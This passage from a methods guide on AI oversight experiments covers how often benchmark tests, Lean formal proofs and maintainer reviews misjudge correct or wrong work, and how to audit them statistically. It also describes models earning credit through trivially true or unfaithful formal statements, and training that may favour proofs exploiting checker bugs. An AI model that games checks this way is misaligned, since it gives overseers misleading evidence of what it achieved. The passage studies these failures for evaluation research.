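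The human-written tests rejected 16.7% of the 635 secure programs, so a = 0.83. The errors were concentrated in a few tasks. On 33 of the 183 tasks with at least one secure program, the human-written tests rejected every secure program. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because the researchers would not have noticed a secure program that both sets of tests rejected.

Datacurve, a company with a rival benchmark, estimated how often SWE-Bench Pro's official tests are wrong, according to VentureBeat. A language model judged patches from ten model configurations on 30 randomly chosen tasks. By its judgments, the tests rejected correct patches 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. If the 24% is a share of correct patches, the tests accept a correct patch with probability a = 0.76. With only 30 tasks, a few bad test suites could account for most of the wrong rejections.

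### What stricter tests cost

A program that passes an enlarged suite must also pass the original tests, so if the programs and their results stay fixed, adding tests cannot increase the number of false passes or reduce the number of false rejections.

Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, measured both effects on programming-contest problems. They had a model write code to generate new test inputs and took the expected outputs from human solutions. They kept a batch of inputs only if at least two solutions gave identical answers. They then ran human contest submissions, some known to be correct and others wrong, on the original tests and on the enlarged suites.

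On 257 problems, the mean false-pass rate fell from 8.27% to 2.11%, but the mean acceptance rate of correct solutions also fell, from 99.99% to 89.98%. The acceptance rate dropped on 134 of the problems, by a median of 6.4 percentage points, and by more than 50 points on 20 of them. It rose on two problems, which extra tests cannot cause. The researchers attribute this to time limits, since the same solution can time out on one run and finish on another.

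If these averages held for 1,000 programs, 600 of them correct, the original tests would give about 33 wrong verdicts, all false passes. The enlarged suites would give about 8 false passes and 60 false rejections, roughly doubling the total. If θ is the share of programs that are correct, the added tests prevent 0.0616(1 − θ) errors per program and cause 0.1001θ new ones. They reduce the total only if θ is below about 0.38, so the same tests could reduce errors when scoring a weak model and increase them when scoring a strong one.

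However, some of the newly rejected solutions were wrong. On one problem, the new tests caught 26 wrong programs that had previously passed and rejected three that were labeled correct. The researchers read those three and concluded that they were mislabeled. On other problems, the tests were flawed. Some inputs broke the problem's stated limits, and some were so large that correct programs ran out of time. Some problems had several valid answers, but the tests accepted only one.

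Chambon and colleagues therefore filtered the new tests before using them. They removed tests on which more than 20% of the correct solutions timed out, or more than 40% crashed or gave the wrong output, up to a limit for each problem. They then dropped any problem whose remaining tests still rejected more than a quarter of its correct solutions. The fall to 89.98% is for the unfiltered tests, and an experimenter who adds tests without similar filtering should expect losses of this kind.

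Better-designed tests can avoid many false rejections. In Wang, Zhao and colleagues' study, the model-written security tests rejected only 2.8% of secure programs, against 16.7% for the human-written ones, and caught slightly more of the insecure programs (98.6% against 98.3%). Most of the human-written tests' false rejections occurred because the tests checked for some detail of the developers' original fix, whereas the model was instructed to test whether an attack succeeds. For example, a website can stop an unauthorised visitor by refusing the request or by redirecting it, and a test of the attack's effect accepts both. The tests that Yu and colleagues had to correct in SWE-ABS were also tied to the developers' fix.

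### Suites that models write from a description

A model that writes tests from a task description alone can't copy details from the developers' fix, but it can make up requirements or miscalculate the expected answers. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked four sizes of Qwen2.5, an older open model, to write test suites for the HumanEval tasks without reasoning first. The suites rejected 94–98% of wrong solutions but accepted only 19–42% of correct ones. A suite that rejects nearly everything will catch nearly every bug, so its catch rate means little on its own.

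The researchers examined why one model's suites failed. Of its 164 suites, 115 ran properly but contained a wrong expected output or an invented requirement, such as an error that the function must raise on inputs the description never mentions. The model had chosen good inputs but got the expected outputs wrong. When the researchers replaced the wrong outputs with the results of a known-correct program, the share of suites that accepted the reference solution rose from 21% to 69%, and the usable suites still caught about 95% of wrong solutions.

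Newer models have similar trouble on larger tasks. *SWEPatchTest* ranks GPT-5.6 Sol first at writing tests for real repositories, but on average the model's test suites accepted only 50.2% of a task's correct patches and rejected 88.6% of the incorrect ones.

### Run known-correct programs through the suite

The most direct way to estimate a is to collect many correct programs that different people or models wrote independently, run them through the suite, and count how many pass.

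The reference solution alone is not enough to estimate how many correct programs the tests reject. In SWE-bench, the reference solution is the developers' fix, which passes the tests by design, even where the tests reject every other solution. In the pylint task, for example, the fix passes because it contains `get_annotation`.

Discarding model-written suites that reject the reference solution is a useful first step. When Chen and colleagues did this, the false-rejection rate of the Qwen suites fell from 58–81% to about 5% or less, though only 20–39% of the suites were left. But they measured that rate on correct solutions that also came from Qwen models. For one set of filtered suites, the rate was 1.0% on Qwen solutions and 6.4% on solutions from other model families. Programs from one family tend to resemble each other, so a varied collection of correct programs gives a more realistic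 estimate.

*SWEPatchTest* shows that test suites that accept the reference solution, here the developers' fix, often reject other correct patches. GPT-5.6 Sol's suites failed on the original code and passed on the developers' fix for 59% of tasks, but they accepted every correct patch for only 29% of tasks. One suite tested a fix to a setting that lists network addresses in Caddy, a web server. It accepted the developers' fix but required an error when the list was empty, which the issue didn't ask for, and it rejected about half of the correct patches.

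The experimenter must establish that the programs are correct without using the suite being tested. *SWEPatchTest* counts a patch as correct if it passes the official tests, so its collection can reveal false rejections by new suites but not by the official ones. In the Caddy task, the official tests check the order of the addresses, which the issue doesn't specify. A patch that lists them in another order counts as incorrect, even if it does everything the issue asks.

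Experts should also read the rejected programs, because some of the "known-correct" labels will be wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes a study in which new tests flagged 16 of 257 patches labelled correct. Inspection showed that ten of the 16 were mislabelled and the other six had been flagged wrongly. Running each rejected program several times will show whether it fails consistently or only when the machine is slow.

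Spreading the programs over many tasks is better than collecting hundreds for a few. All the programs for one task run against the same tests, so 20 correct programs for each of ten tasks give 200 verdicts but sample only ten test suites.

Tests that allow a numerical margin of error also need a check that the method prescribed by the specification can meet that margin. Liu, Dai and colleagues solved each case with the prescribed method and recorded its accuracy. They found four margins that the method could not meet, so an agent that followed the instructions perfectly would have failed.

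When no correct programs are available, the experimenter can look for programs that fail in the same way. Liu, Dai and colleagues found the undefined currency factor because three models had independently produced the same figures, which differed from the expected ones. Such agreement is a reason to investigate the test but doesn't prove it wrong, since models can share a mistake or the fault can lie elsewhere. In another case, four programs agreed on the area of a shape, but the reference answer differed and was right. The shape was a polygon whose sides crossed, and the software that generated the reference answers had repaired it before measuring it, while the grading software had not.

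## Check what a machine-checked proof has established

An accepted Lean proof establishes the formal statement, but the overseer usually judged a claim written in ordinary mathematical language. The proof can settle whether the overseer was right only if the formal statement is faithful, that is, if it means the same thing as the original claim.

### From the claim to the score

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, describe five steps between a mathematical problem and a model's reported score. Each step guarantees something different:

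1. *The informal claim.* Nothing guarantees that it is clear or true. One problem in ProverBench, a set of 325 Lean problems, gives the solution of an equation with two variables swapped, so even a perfect translation of it would be false.
2. *The formal statement.* Lean checks that the statement is well formed, so that every symbol has a definition and the types fit together. It does not compare the statement with the claim.
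3. *The proof.* A person or a model writes it, and nobody has to trust them.
4. *The kernel's check.* If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms that the proof uses. This assumes that the proof does not exploit a bug in the kernel.
5. *The reported score.* A program counts the accepted proofs, and it can miscount. Versions of Lean before 4.20 sometimes reported success for a theorem that had never reached the kernel. At least three proofs credited to the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 were of this kind.

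If the overseer judged a written proof, Lean's result may not settle whether that proof is correct. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) points out that a model's translation of a written proof into Lean counts as successful once Lean accepts it, even if the model changed the argument. The paper argues that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, because the Lean proof does not match the written one.

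The theorem does not depend on the written argument. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a library of formal statements that Google DeepMind maintains, and reports that OpenAI's Lean proof uses the library's own statement, changing only such things as notation. An overseer who reports a mistake in the written proof could therefore be right even though the theorem has been proved in Lean. The experimenter has to decide in advance whether the overseer is judging the claim or the argument.

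### A missing condition can make a true claim unprovable

A well-known theorem says that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (On the real line, a compact set is one that is closed and bounded, such as the interval from 0 to 1.) A direct translation would be:

*For every compact set K and every continuous function f from K to the real numbers, there is a point x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K.*

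This statement is false because K could be empty. The empty set is compact, and any function on it is continuous because there is no point where continuity could fail. But the statement requires a point x in K, and the empty set has no points. Mathematicians often leave out the word "nonempty" because everyone understands it, whereas Lean checks the statement as written. Since no valid proof exists, the reference will never accept the theorem, and an overseer who correctly calls the intended theorem true will lose a mark. Adding the hypothesis that K is nonempty repairs the statement.

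Leaving out a hypothesis, a condition that a theorem assumes, makes the theorem stronger and harder to prove because its conclusion must hold in more cases. If G and H are hypotheses and C is the conclusion, then "G implies C" guarantees that "G and H together imply C", but not the other way round. A proof of the version with a missing hypothesis therefore also proves the original claim. But the stronger version may be false or much harder to prove, which leads to false rejections.

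Omitting a hypothesis can make a statement stronger and harder to prove, but Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe statements with missing hypotheses as weaker and easier to prove. One of their examples is a textbook exercise about linear maps on a finite-dimensional vector space, whose formal version omits "finite-dimensional". Contrary to their claim that the result needs this condition, it holds in every vector space, given the axiom of choice, which is one of Lean's standard axioms. A proof of the formal statement would therefore still solve the exercise.

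### Statements that are too easy to prove

Dropping part of the conclusion makes a theorem weaker. A problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof of an inequality about the sides of a triangle, and then asks when equality holds. Several versions of the benchmark miniF2F contain only the inequality, so a model gets full credit without determining when equality holds.

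Some conditions look like hypotheses but belong to the conclusion. One exercise asks for a proof that every group with 312 elements has a certain kind of subgroup for some prime p that divides 312. The proof has to find p, so it must also show that p is prime. One formal version left out that requirement, so p = 1 satisfies the statement trivially.

Adding a hypothesis also weakens a theorem, because the theorem covers fewer cases. If the hypotheses contradict each other, the theorem covers no cases, and Lean will correctly accept a proof of any conclusion, because anything follows from a contradiction.

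This happened with a problem in the benchmark CombiBench about an infinite repeating sequence of letters whose shortest period is N. The formal version required that no natural number smaller than N be a period. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and shifting a sequence by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 is a period of every sequence and no sequence can meet the requirement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues show a model's proof that derives this contradiction without addressing the actual problem. The benchmark has since adopted a corrected statement.

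A statement that is too weak causes false passes. The false-pass rate b is then above zero even if the kernel works perfectly.

### Subtraction and division in Lean

Lean's arithmetic gives an answer even where ordinary mathematics has none. Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, which don't include −1. It also defines division by zero as 0. These conventions don't make Lean inconsistent, but they can change the meaning of a formula copied from a textbook.

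In one problem, P = t² − 12t + 180 for t from 1 to 6, and the task is to find when P equals 160. The answer is t = 2, because 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. The formal version declared t a natural number, so Lean calculates 4 − 24 as 0 and P as 180, and the correct answer cannot be proved. Declaring t an integer would fix the statement.

Lean defines 1/0 as 0, which can make a false mathematical claim provable and a true one false. For example, no real number x satisfies 1/x = 0 in ordinary mathematics, but x = 0 does in Lean.

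Mathlib similarly defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a theorem that any nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. In Lean, the set containing only the zero matrix meets both conditions but does not contain the identity. The formal statement needed the extra hypothesis that every matrix in the set is invertible.

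### An audit of five Lean benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs to look for such faults in miniF2F, ProverBench, CombiBench, ProofNet and FormalMath. One program tries to prove from a statement's hypotheses that any divisor in it is not zero, and reports a finding if it fails. Other programs look for small numbers that make the statement false, or try to derive a contradiction from its hypotheses.

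The programs reported 4,833 findings in 10,318 statements, but these totals don't give the share of statements that are faulty. They cover 13 released versions of the five benchmarks, so many problems are counted several times, and one statement can produce several findings. Many findings are also false alarms. The researchers checked 55 findings from ProverBench by hand and found that 13 were harmless. The programs also miss some faulty statements, because they can't detect that a translation has left out half the problem.

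The programs could certify the fault mechanically for 398 of the findings, for instance with a counterexample. Half of these (199) appear to flag axioms in the ProverBench files. An axiom that asserts the answer is a serious fault, because a prover can cite it, but it is not a mistranslation. The count of 398 is therefore no better than the count of 4,833 as an estimate of how often people and models mistranslate claims.

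The audit's researchers also hand-corrected 20 statements with certified faults, all of them unprovable. Two provers had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected statements and the other solved two, so the faults had been lowering their scores. Faults can also raise scores. In ProofNet, provers did worse after people repaired statements that had been too weak. The two effects can partly cancel, so a plausible overall score doesn't show that the statements are sound.

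In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) compared the formal and informal versions of all 488 problems in miniF2F. The two versions differed for more than half the problems. Sixteen of the formal statements were unprovable, and many others were much easier than the original contest problems.

Ospanov and colleagues also had models translate the informal problems into Lean and prove the translated statements. With the best pair of models, Lean accepted proofs for 77.5% of the test problems. When the researchers gave no credit for translations that greatly simplified the problem, the score fell to 49.2%. More than a third of the accepted proofs had therefore established something much easier than the contest problem.

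Careful review can keep the effect much smaller. An audit of 100 statements from *Formal Conjectures* found 14 unfaithful. Only three of these were weak enough to risk a false pass, so the share of unfaithful statements differs from the false-pass rate. Four others were unprovable, and the remaining seven had changed in meaning but were at least as hard to prove as the originals.

### How often a model's translations are unfaithful

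If an experiment uses new claims, it needs new formal statements, which a model often writes. Zhang and colleagues tested an agent built on GPT-5.2 on 227 statements from four university textbooks. The agent could search for definitions, get a draft from another model and read Lean's error messages. It produced 198 formal statements that compiled, meaning Lean accepted them as well formed.

Two models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, then graded how faithful each compiling statement was to the original. The researchers accepted the 131 statements that both models graded at least 9 out of 10, and rejected 67.

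The two judging models also make mistakes, so the researchers ran two human audits:

- Three reviewers examined all 67 rejected statements. The majority confirmed that 54 were unfaithful and considered the other 13 faithful.
- One expert examined a random sample of 70 accepted statements and found three unfaithful.

Together, the audits suggest that about 30% of the 198 compiling statements are unfaithful. At a rate of 3 in 70, about 5.6 of the 131 accepted statements would be unfaithful, and adding the 54 confirmed rejections gives about 60. Allowing for the small sample of accepted statements, the range is roughly 28% to 35%.

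The true uncertainty is larger because the reviewers also made mistakes. On a set made up mostly of these rejected statements, each pair of reviewers agreed only 70–75% of the time, and checks in Lean showed that a majority of reviewers had approved at least three unfaithful statements across the audits. The 30% figure applies only to this agent, and two newer models appear to make far fewer such errors.

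Lean's error messages helped the agent write statements that compiled, but many of those statements were unfaithful. A model can get rid of an error message by changing what the theorem claims. Without tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 compiling statements, of which the judges accepted 45 and rejected 9. With the error messages alone, it produced 203, of which they accepted 127 and rejected 76.

One of the agent's compiling statements was about when a function has a logarithm. The original theorem includes a condition on every loop in the function's domain. The formal version of that condition never used the loop, so it was always true. The statement therefore implies that every analytic function that is never zero has a logarithm, which is false for g(z) = z on the complex plane without 0.

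### Check that the statement is faithful

Before anyone relies on a proof, an expert should compare the formal statement with the original claim. The expert should also read every definition the statement uses, but doesn't need to read the proof. *Formal Conjectures* gives an example in which a definition required all of a polynomial's coefficients to be odd. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and those above its highest power are zero. Since zero is even, no polynomial met the definition, and any theorem about all such polynomials would have been trivially true.

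Short test theorems can expose this kind of mistake. Here, an attempt to prove that x + 1 has only odd coefficients would have failed. The *Formal Conjectures* library contains 2,144 test statements, many of which check its definitions.

A model can help with the reading, but experimenters should first compare its judgments with experts' judgments. In Ospanov and colleagues' study, an automated judge approved 97.5% of one translator's statements for the test problems, while human reviewers approved 62.7%. The pair of judges in *Beyond Compilation* did much better: their verdict matched the human majority on 54 of 59 randomly chosen statements from a different system.

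Next, the experimenter can ask a prover to disprove the statement and, separately, to derive a contradiction from its hypotheses alone. Extreme cases such as 0, 1 and the empty set are worth trying because readers easily overlook them. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* regularly run automated provers on the library, and say that the proofs and disproofs mainly reveal unfaithful statements. Contributors have fixed 291 such statements so far. Even if these checks find nothing, the statement may be too weak, because a weakened theorem can be true and have consistent hypotheses.

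Another check is to have someone else translate the claim independently and then try to prove the two formal statements equivalent. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) explains why each statement must imply the other. A statement that is too strong still implies the intended one, and the intended one implies any statement that is too weak, so a check in one direction would miss one of these faults. For an accepted proof to establish the claim, the formal statement only has to imply the intended one. The reverse implication matters when the prover disproves the formal statement.

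The equivalence proof also has to use the statement it starts from. Otherwise, any two theorems that Lean can prove would count as equivalent, because the prover could ignore one and prove the other directly. Zhang and colleagues enforced this rule when they compared 183 pairs of accepted translations. They proved 113 pairs equivalent and could not determine whether the other 70 were. If both translators misread the claim in the same way, their translations can be equivalent and still wrong.

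### Check the proof and the checker

Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses at most three standard axioms, and any others need an explanation. If a proof contains the placeholder "sorry", for example, an extra axiom appears in the list.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) checks proofs with a tool called Comparator, which keeps its own trusted copy of the formal statement. Comparator accepts a proof only if the theorem and all the definitions behind it match that copy, the proof uses no axioms beyond the standard three, and the kernel accepts the whole proof in a fresh run. The experimenter still has to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment they run in.

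People often skip such checks. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, explains how to test AI-written code before relying on it and reports that nobody had yet systematically tested the code in the OpenAI papers.

The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed bugs that could make it accept a false theorem. Patrick Hulin found one of them with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026). Another bug let Lean accept a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. An outdated version of an independent checker accepted the false proof too, because of an unrelated bug that the checker's developers had already fixed, according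 to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* by Lean's creator (de Moura, 2026).

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that independent checkers are worthwhile. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. But Lean's developers fixed more bugs in August, and The Lean Language Reference notes that some of these could get past Comparator unless the user also ran an external checker.

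An independent checker helps most when its developers wrote it separately. The checker lean4lean shared the Collatz bug because its developer had adapted the relevant part from Lean's own kernel. Since version 4.35.0, Lean has come with four additional checkers and a command that runs a proof through all of them (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of the four has a formal proof that it is consistent, although Lean's official kernel checked that proof.

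Important results may justify using a second proof assistant. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, used Isabelle to check an AI-assisted counterexample that others had already checked in Lean. Moving to another proof assistant also requires rewriting the statement, which gives researchers another chance to notice a mistranslation.

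For most oversight experiments, unfaithful statements are a much bigger concern than checker bugs. The false Collatz proof relied on a specially constructed exploit, whereas the agent in *Beyond Compilation* mistranslated about 30% of its compiling statements while trying to get them right. Checker bugs matter more if a model's reward depends on Lean accepting its proofs, because training may favour proofs that exploit a bug.

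### When the prover finds no proof

A failed proof search is only weak evidence that a claim is false. The evidence is even weaker if the prover rarely succeeds or a mistranslation has made the formal statement unprovable.

Suppose again that 600 of 1,000 claims are true and a prover finds proofs for 450 of them. Of the 550 claims without a proof, 150 are true, or 27%. If a weaker prover had found only 18 proofs, 582 of the remaining 982 claims would be true, or 59%. Each claim had a 60% chance of being true before either prover ran, so the weaker prover's failure to prove a claim is almost no evidence that the claim is false.

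An experimenter can learn more by asking the prover to prove either the claim or its negation. Each claim is then proved, disproved or left unresolved. Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark does this with 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all of which were unsolved in August 2026. Each of the five models had one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra proved one conjecture, disproved another and left 66 unresolved, while the other four models resolved none.

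By 29 October, people and models had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), so at least 15 of the 66 that GPT-6 Astra had left unresolved could be proved or disproved. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra proved two more conjectures, each in only one of three attempts.

Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a model may also find a correct argument but fail to express it in Lean, for instance because Mathlib lacks a standard result the argument needs. In principle, a conjecture can be independent of Lean's axioms, so that neither it nor its negation has a proof. The experimenter should report unresolved claims separately and not count them as false.

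A disproof is much stronger evidence than a failed search, but it applies only to the formal statement. A prover could easily disprove the formal version of the theorem about maximum values by using the empty set as a counterexample, even though the original theorem is true. Disproving a formal statement also refutes the intended claim if the statement is weaker than the claim, but leaves the claim open if the statement is stronger. An expert should therefore read the counterexample before the experimenter marks the overseer wrong.

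### What a proved property of a program leaves out

Proof checkers can also verify programs. The formal statement then describes a property of the program, such as that it never reads memory it should not. A proof can cover every input that meets the stated conditions, but the proved property may be only a small part of what the program is supposed to do.

Suppose someone proves that a sorting program always returns a list in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list has that property too. The formal statement also has to require the output to contain the same items as the input. Omitting that requirement is the same fault as dropping part of a theorem's conclusion.

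A security proof can leave out just as much. For example, the developers of a software library might prove only that single-threaded test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

This result rules out memory errors, a dangerous class of bugs, but it doesn't cover larger inputs, multithreaded programs, or programs that use the library differently from the test programs. It also doesn't show that the library gives correct answers, because a program can return the wrong number without any memory error.

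Whether such a proof is a good reference depends on the question the overseer answered. If the question was whether these test programs are free of memory errors within the stated limits, the proof is close to conclusive. If the question was whether the library is correct, many incorrect programs could have the same proof, and an overseer who found a real calculation error would lose a mark for it.

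The experimenter also has to check which version of the code the proof covers. If the developers found and patched a bug before they proved the property, the proof applies only to the patched version, and an overseer who reported the bug in the original was right.

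## Choose which results experts should review

In an audit, experts review a sample of results to estimate how often the reference errs. Expert review can take a lot of time. For example, four Lean specialists spent about eight person-months labelling the benchmark in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026). An experimenter therefore has to decide which results to review and how many.

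With tests, most of the doubtful results are passes, so experts should spend most of their reviews on those. With proofs, experts need to check whether the accepted formal statements are faithful and whether the unproved claims are true. In the earlier example, 150 of the 550 unproved claims were true, so there is a lot of doubt about that group. But an expert can check faithfulness by reading a statement and its definitions, whereas settling an unproved claim may require finding a proof. No expert knows whether an open conjecture is true, so an experiment is easier to audit if it uses claims that experts have already settled.

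Reviewers of formal statements should look first for missing parts and extra hypotheses, because both faults tend to cause false passes. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026), an audit of Lean translations of a textbook, found that the most common mismatch was translating only part of a multi-part statement, and that added hypotheses also recurred. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) compared 98 items from mathematical papers with three Lean projects. Only 7 had a faithful statement with a complete proof, 23 had a partial match, and 50 had no counterpart.

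### How many passes to review

In the running example, the tests accept 700 of 1,000 programs. Suppose an expert reviews a random 100 of those 700 and finds 14 wrong. Then about 86% of the accepted programs are correct. If every rejected program is wrong, θ is about 0.86 × 0.70 = 0.60.

The 95% margin of error on the 86% is 1.96 × √(0.86 × 0.14/100) = 0.068. Multiplying by 0.70 gives a margin of about 0.05 on θ.

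Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, apply the same kind of audit to medical records. An algorithm searches the records for patients whose breast cancer has returned, and clinicians review every patient it flags and a random sample of the rest. Because the reviewers have read part of a fixed set of records, only the unread part is uncertain, which reduces the margin. In the running example, the expert has read one pass in seven, so the margin on θ is multiplied by √(1 − 1/7), which brings it down to 0.044. This correction applies only if the question is about these 1,000 programs. Estimating how the model will do on new tasks requires the larger margin and an allowance for the choice of tasks.

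Before the audit, an experimenter can guess the share of errors and work backward from the desired margin on θ to the number of reviews needed. If about 14% of the passes are wrong, a margin of 0.05 requires 80 reviews, 0.03 requires 185, and 0.02 requires 313.

### Review some of the rejections too

The estimate of 0.60 assumes that the tests reject no correct programs. Suppose the expert also reviews 30 of the 300 rejected programs and finds that all are wrong. Some of the other 270 could still be correct. If 10% of the rejected programs were correct, a sample of 30 would miss them all about 4% of the time. So up to about 10% of the rejected programs could plausibly be correct, which is 30 programs, or 3 percentage points of θ.

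When tests are weaker, far more of the rejected work can be correct. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) had programmers write new tests for 200 programs that had passed model-written tests and 100 that had failed them. Of the programs that had failed, 49% passed the tests written by junior experts. Some of those programs may still have been wrong, but auditing only the programs that passed the original tests would have given no sign of the problem.

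In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) sampled 90 Django patches that had passed SWE-bench's original tests. The SWE-ABS tests had rejected 60 of them and accepted 30. AI agents and the three researchers rechecked every label against written rules. They relabeled eight of the 60 rejected patches as correct, mostly because the failing test checked a detail that the issue didn't specify. They also relabeled three of the 30 accepted patches as wrong, because each mishandled an input that the developers' fix handles and no test covers.

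Shen and colleagues report that the SWE-ABS tests reject 16.7% of passing Django patches. If the 90 patches were representative, correcting only the rejections would lower the estimated share of passing patches that are wrong to about 14%. Correcting both rejections and acceptances would raise it to about 23%, because the tests accept five times as many patches as they reject. Auditing only the rejections would therefore move the estimate in the wrong direction. The 23% figure is rough because it relies on three errors found in 30 accepted patches, and the true error rate among accepted patches could be anywhere from 2% to 27%.

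The side that most needs review can also change as models improve. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the translations that model judges rejected from their GPT-5.2 agent were unfaithful. But when GPT-5.2 judged translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, it rejected 54, and two other AI systems, one of them Opus 5.5 itself, reviewed those rejections and classified only 4 as translation errors. When a model makes few mistakes, there are few real errors for a judge to reject, so most of the rejections can be the judge's mistakes.

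Neyman allocation, a rule from survey statistics, divides reviews between groups in proportion to N × √(s(1 − s)), where N is the group's size and s is its expected share of errors. If s is 14% for the passes and a guessed 5% for the rejections, the rule splits 130 reviews into 102 passes and 28 rejections, close to the 100 and 30 used above. A guess of zero would give the rejections no reviews, so nobody could discover that the guess was wrong. Tang and colleagues avoid this by adding 0.5 to the number of errors in a pilot sample and 1 to the sample's size. With no errors in 30 reviews, the estimate is then 0.5/31, or 1.6%.

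### Sample suspicious results more heavily, then weight them

Experts find more errors per hour if they review the results that look suspicious, but the error rate among those results doesn't apply to the rest. For example, Wang, Pradel and Liu read only patches that behaved differently from the developers' fix. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) reports that they confirmed 28.6% of these as incorrect. That rate can't be used to estimate errors among the 70% of passing patches with no detected difference. If 5% of those were also wrong, they would add 3.5 percentage points to the share of passing patches that are wrong.

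Medical researchers call this problem partial verification bias. Evaluators can correct for it by giving every result some chance of selection and then weighting the reviewed results. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) describes inverse probability weighting, which counts each reviewed result as one divided by its chance of selection.

Suppose an automatic check marks 100 of the 700 passes as suspicious, and an expert has time for 100 reviews.

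| Group of passes | Size | Reviewed | Found wrong | Weight | Estimated wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 100 | 40 | 24 | 2.5 | 60 |
| Others | 600 | 60 | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 700 | 100 | 28 | | 100 |

Without weights, 28% of the passes would appear to be wrong programs. With weights, the share is 100/700, or 14%, and θ is again 0.60. If the expert had reviewed only the 100 suspicious passes, the audit would have found 60 wrong programs and missed 40, and the estimate of θ would have been 0.64.

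The margin on θ is now about 0.038, only slightly smaller than the 0.044 for a simple random sample of 100, even though the check concentrates errors well. Neyman allocation would do slightly better. It would assign only about 25 reviews to the suspicious group, because most of the remaining uncertainty is in the 600 ordinary passes. In Tang and colleagues' simulations, uneven sampling helped when errors were concentrated in high-risk groups and made little difference when the risk scores predicted errors poorly.

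Reviewing only the results where the overseer and the tests disagree has a similar flaw. Shen and colleagues point out that labels could then change only in the overseer's favour.

### METR's maintainer study

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*, published in March 2026, is one of the most informative audits of a test suite by people who know the code, and it shows how much such an audit depends on its reviewers. METR recruited four maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. Their three projects supply 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and either accepted each patch or requested changes.

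As a baseline, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches, a random half of the fixes that the projects had adopted, and accepted 68% of them. The maintainers weren't told who had written each patch, although METR notes that they might have recognised an adopted fix or guessed from the code's style. They could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, and METR asked them to ignore missing tests. They saw several patches for the same issue, but METR found no sign that the order affected their decisions.

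Averaged over the five models, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the test pass rate. To allow for the maintainers' rejection of good work, METR divided the acceptance rate by 0.68, which reduced the gap to 24.2 points. These gaps imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and that the maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. The maintainers therefore rejected about 60% of the passing patches, or about 42% after the adjustment.

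METR's standard error for the gap, 2.7 points, leaves out the uncertainty in the baseline. With only 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate could be between about 54% and 80%. That alone would put the gap between about 15 and 29 points.

The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so a large gap there could reflect either a strict maintainer or a weak test suite. METR found weaker evidence that the gap was growing, but the trend was not statistically significant among models that were state of the art when released.

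### Separate wrong programs from untidy ones

METR attributed "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The 24-point gap also includes patches that work but are badly written, so an experimenter can't use it to calculate what share of passing patches don't work.

The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection, so a patch they rejected for its style may also contain a bug they didn't record. In an earlier, smaller study, *Research Update* (2025), METR staff scored each patch separately for core functionality, tests, documentation, formatting and other quality problems. An audit of correctness should use separate scores like these, so that anyone can count the functional failures alone.

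### The patches that failed the tests

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failed patches covering 27 issues. It found one issue (3.7%) where a valid patch had failed the tests.

With only 27 issues, the true share could be as high as about 19%. If the maintainers would have accepted 19% of all the failed patches, the adjusted gap would shrink from 24 points to about 12. METR also took the 31 patches from a pilot and a later check rather than choosing them at random. OpenAI's audits found overly strict tests, which is another reason to doubt the assumption. A random sample of failed patches would have tested it much better.

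The 3.7% is the share of rejected work that is good. METR calls it a false-negative rate, but it differs from the false-rejection rate, which is the share of good work that the tests reject.

### What dividing by 68% assumes

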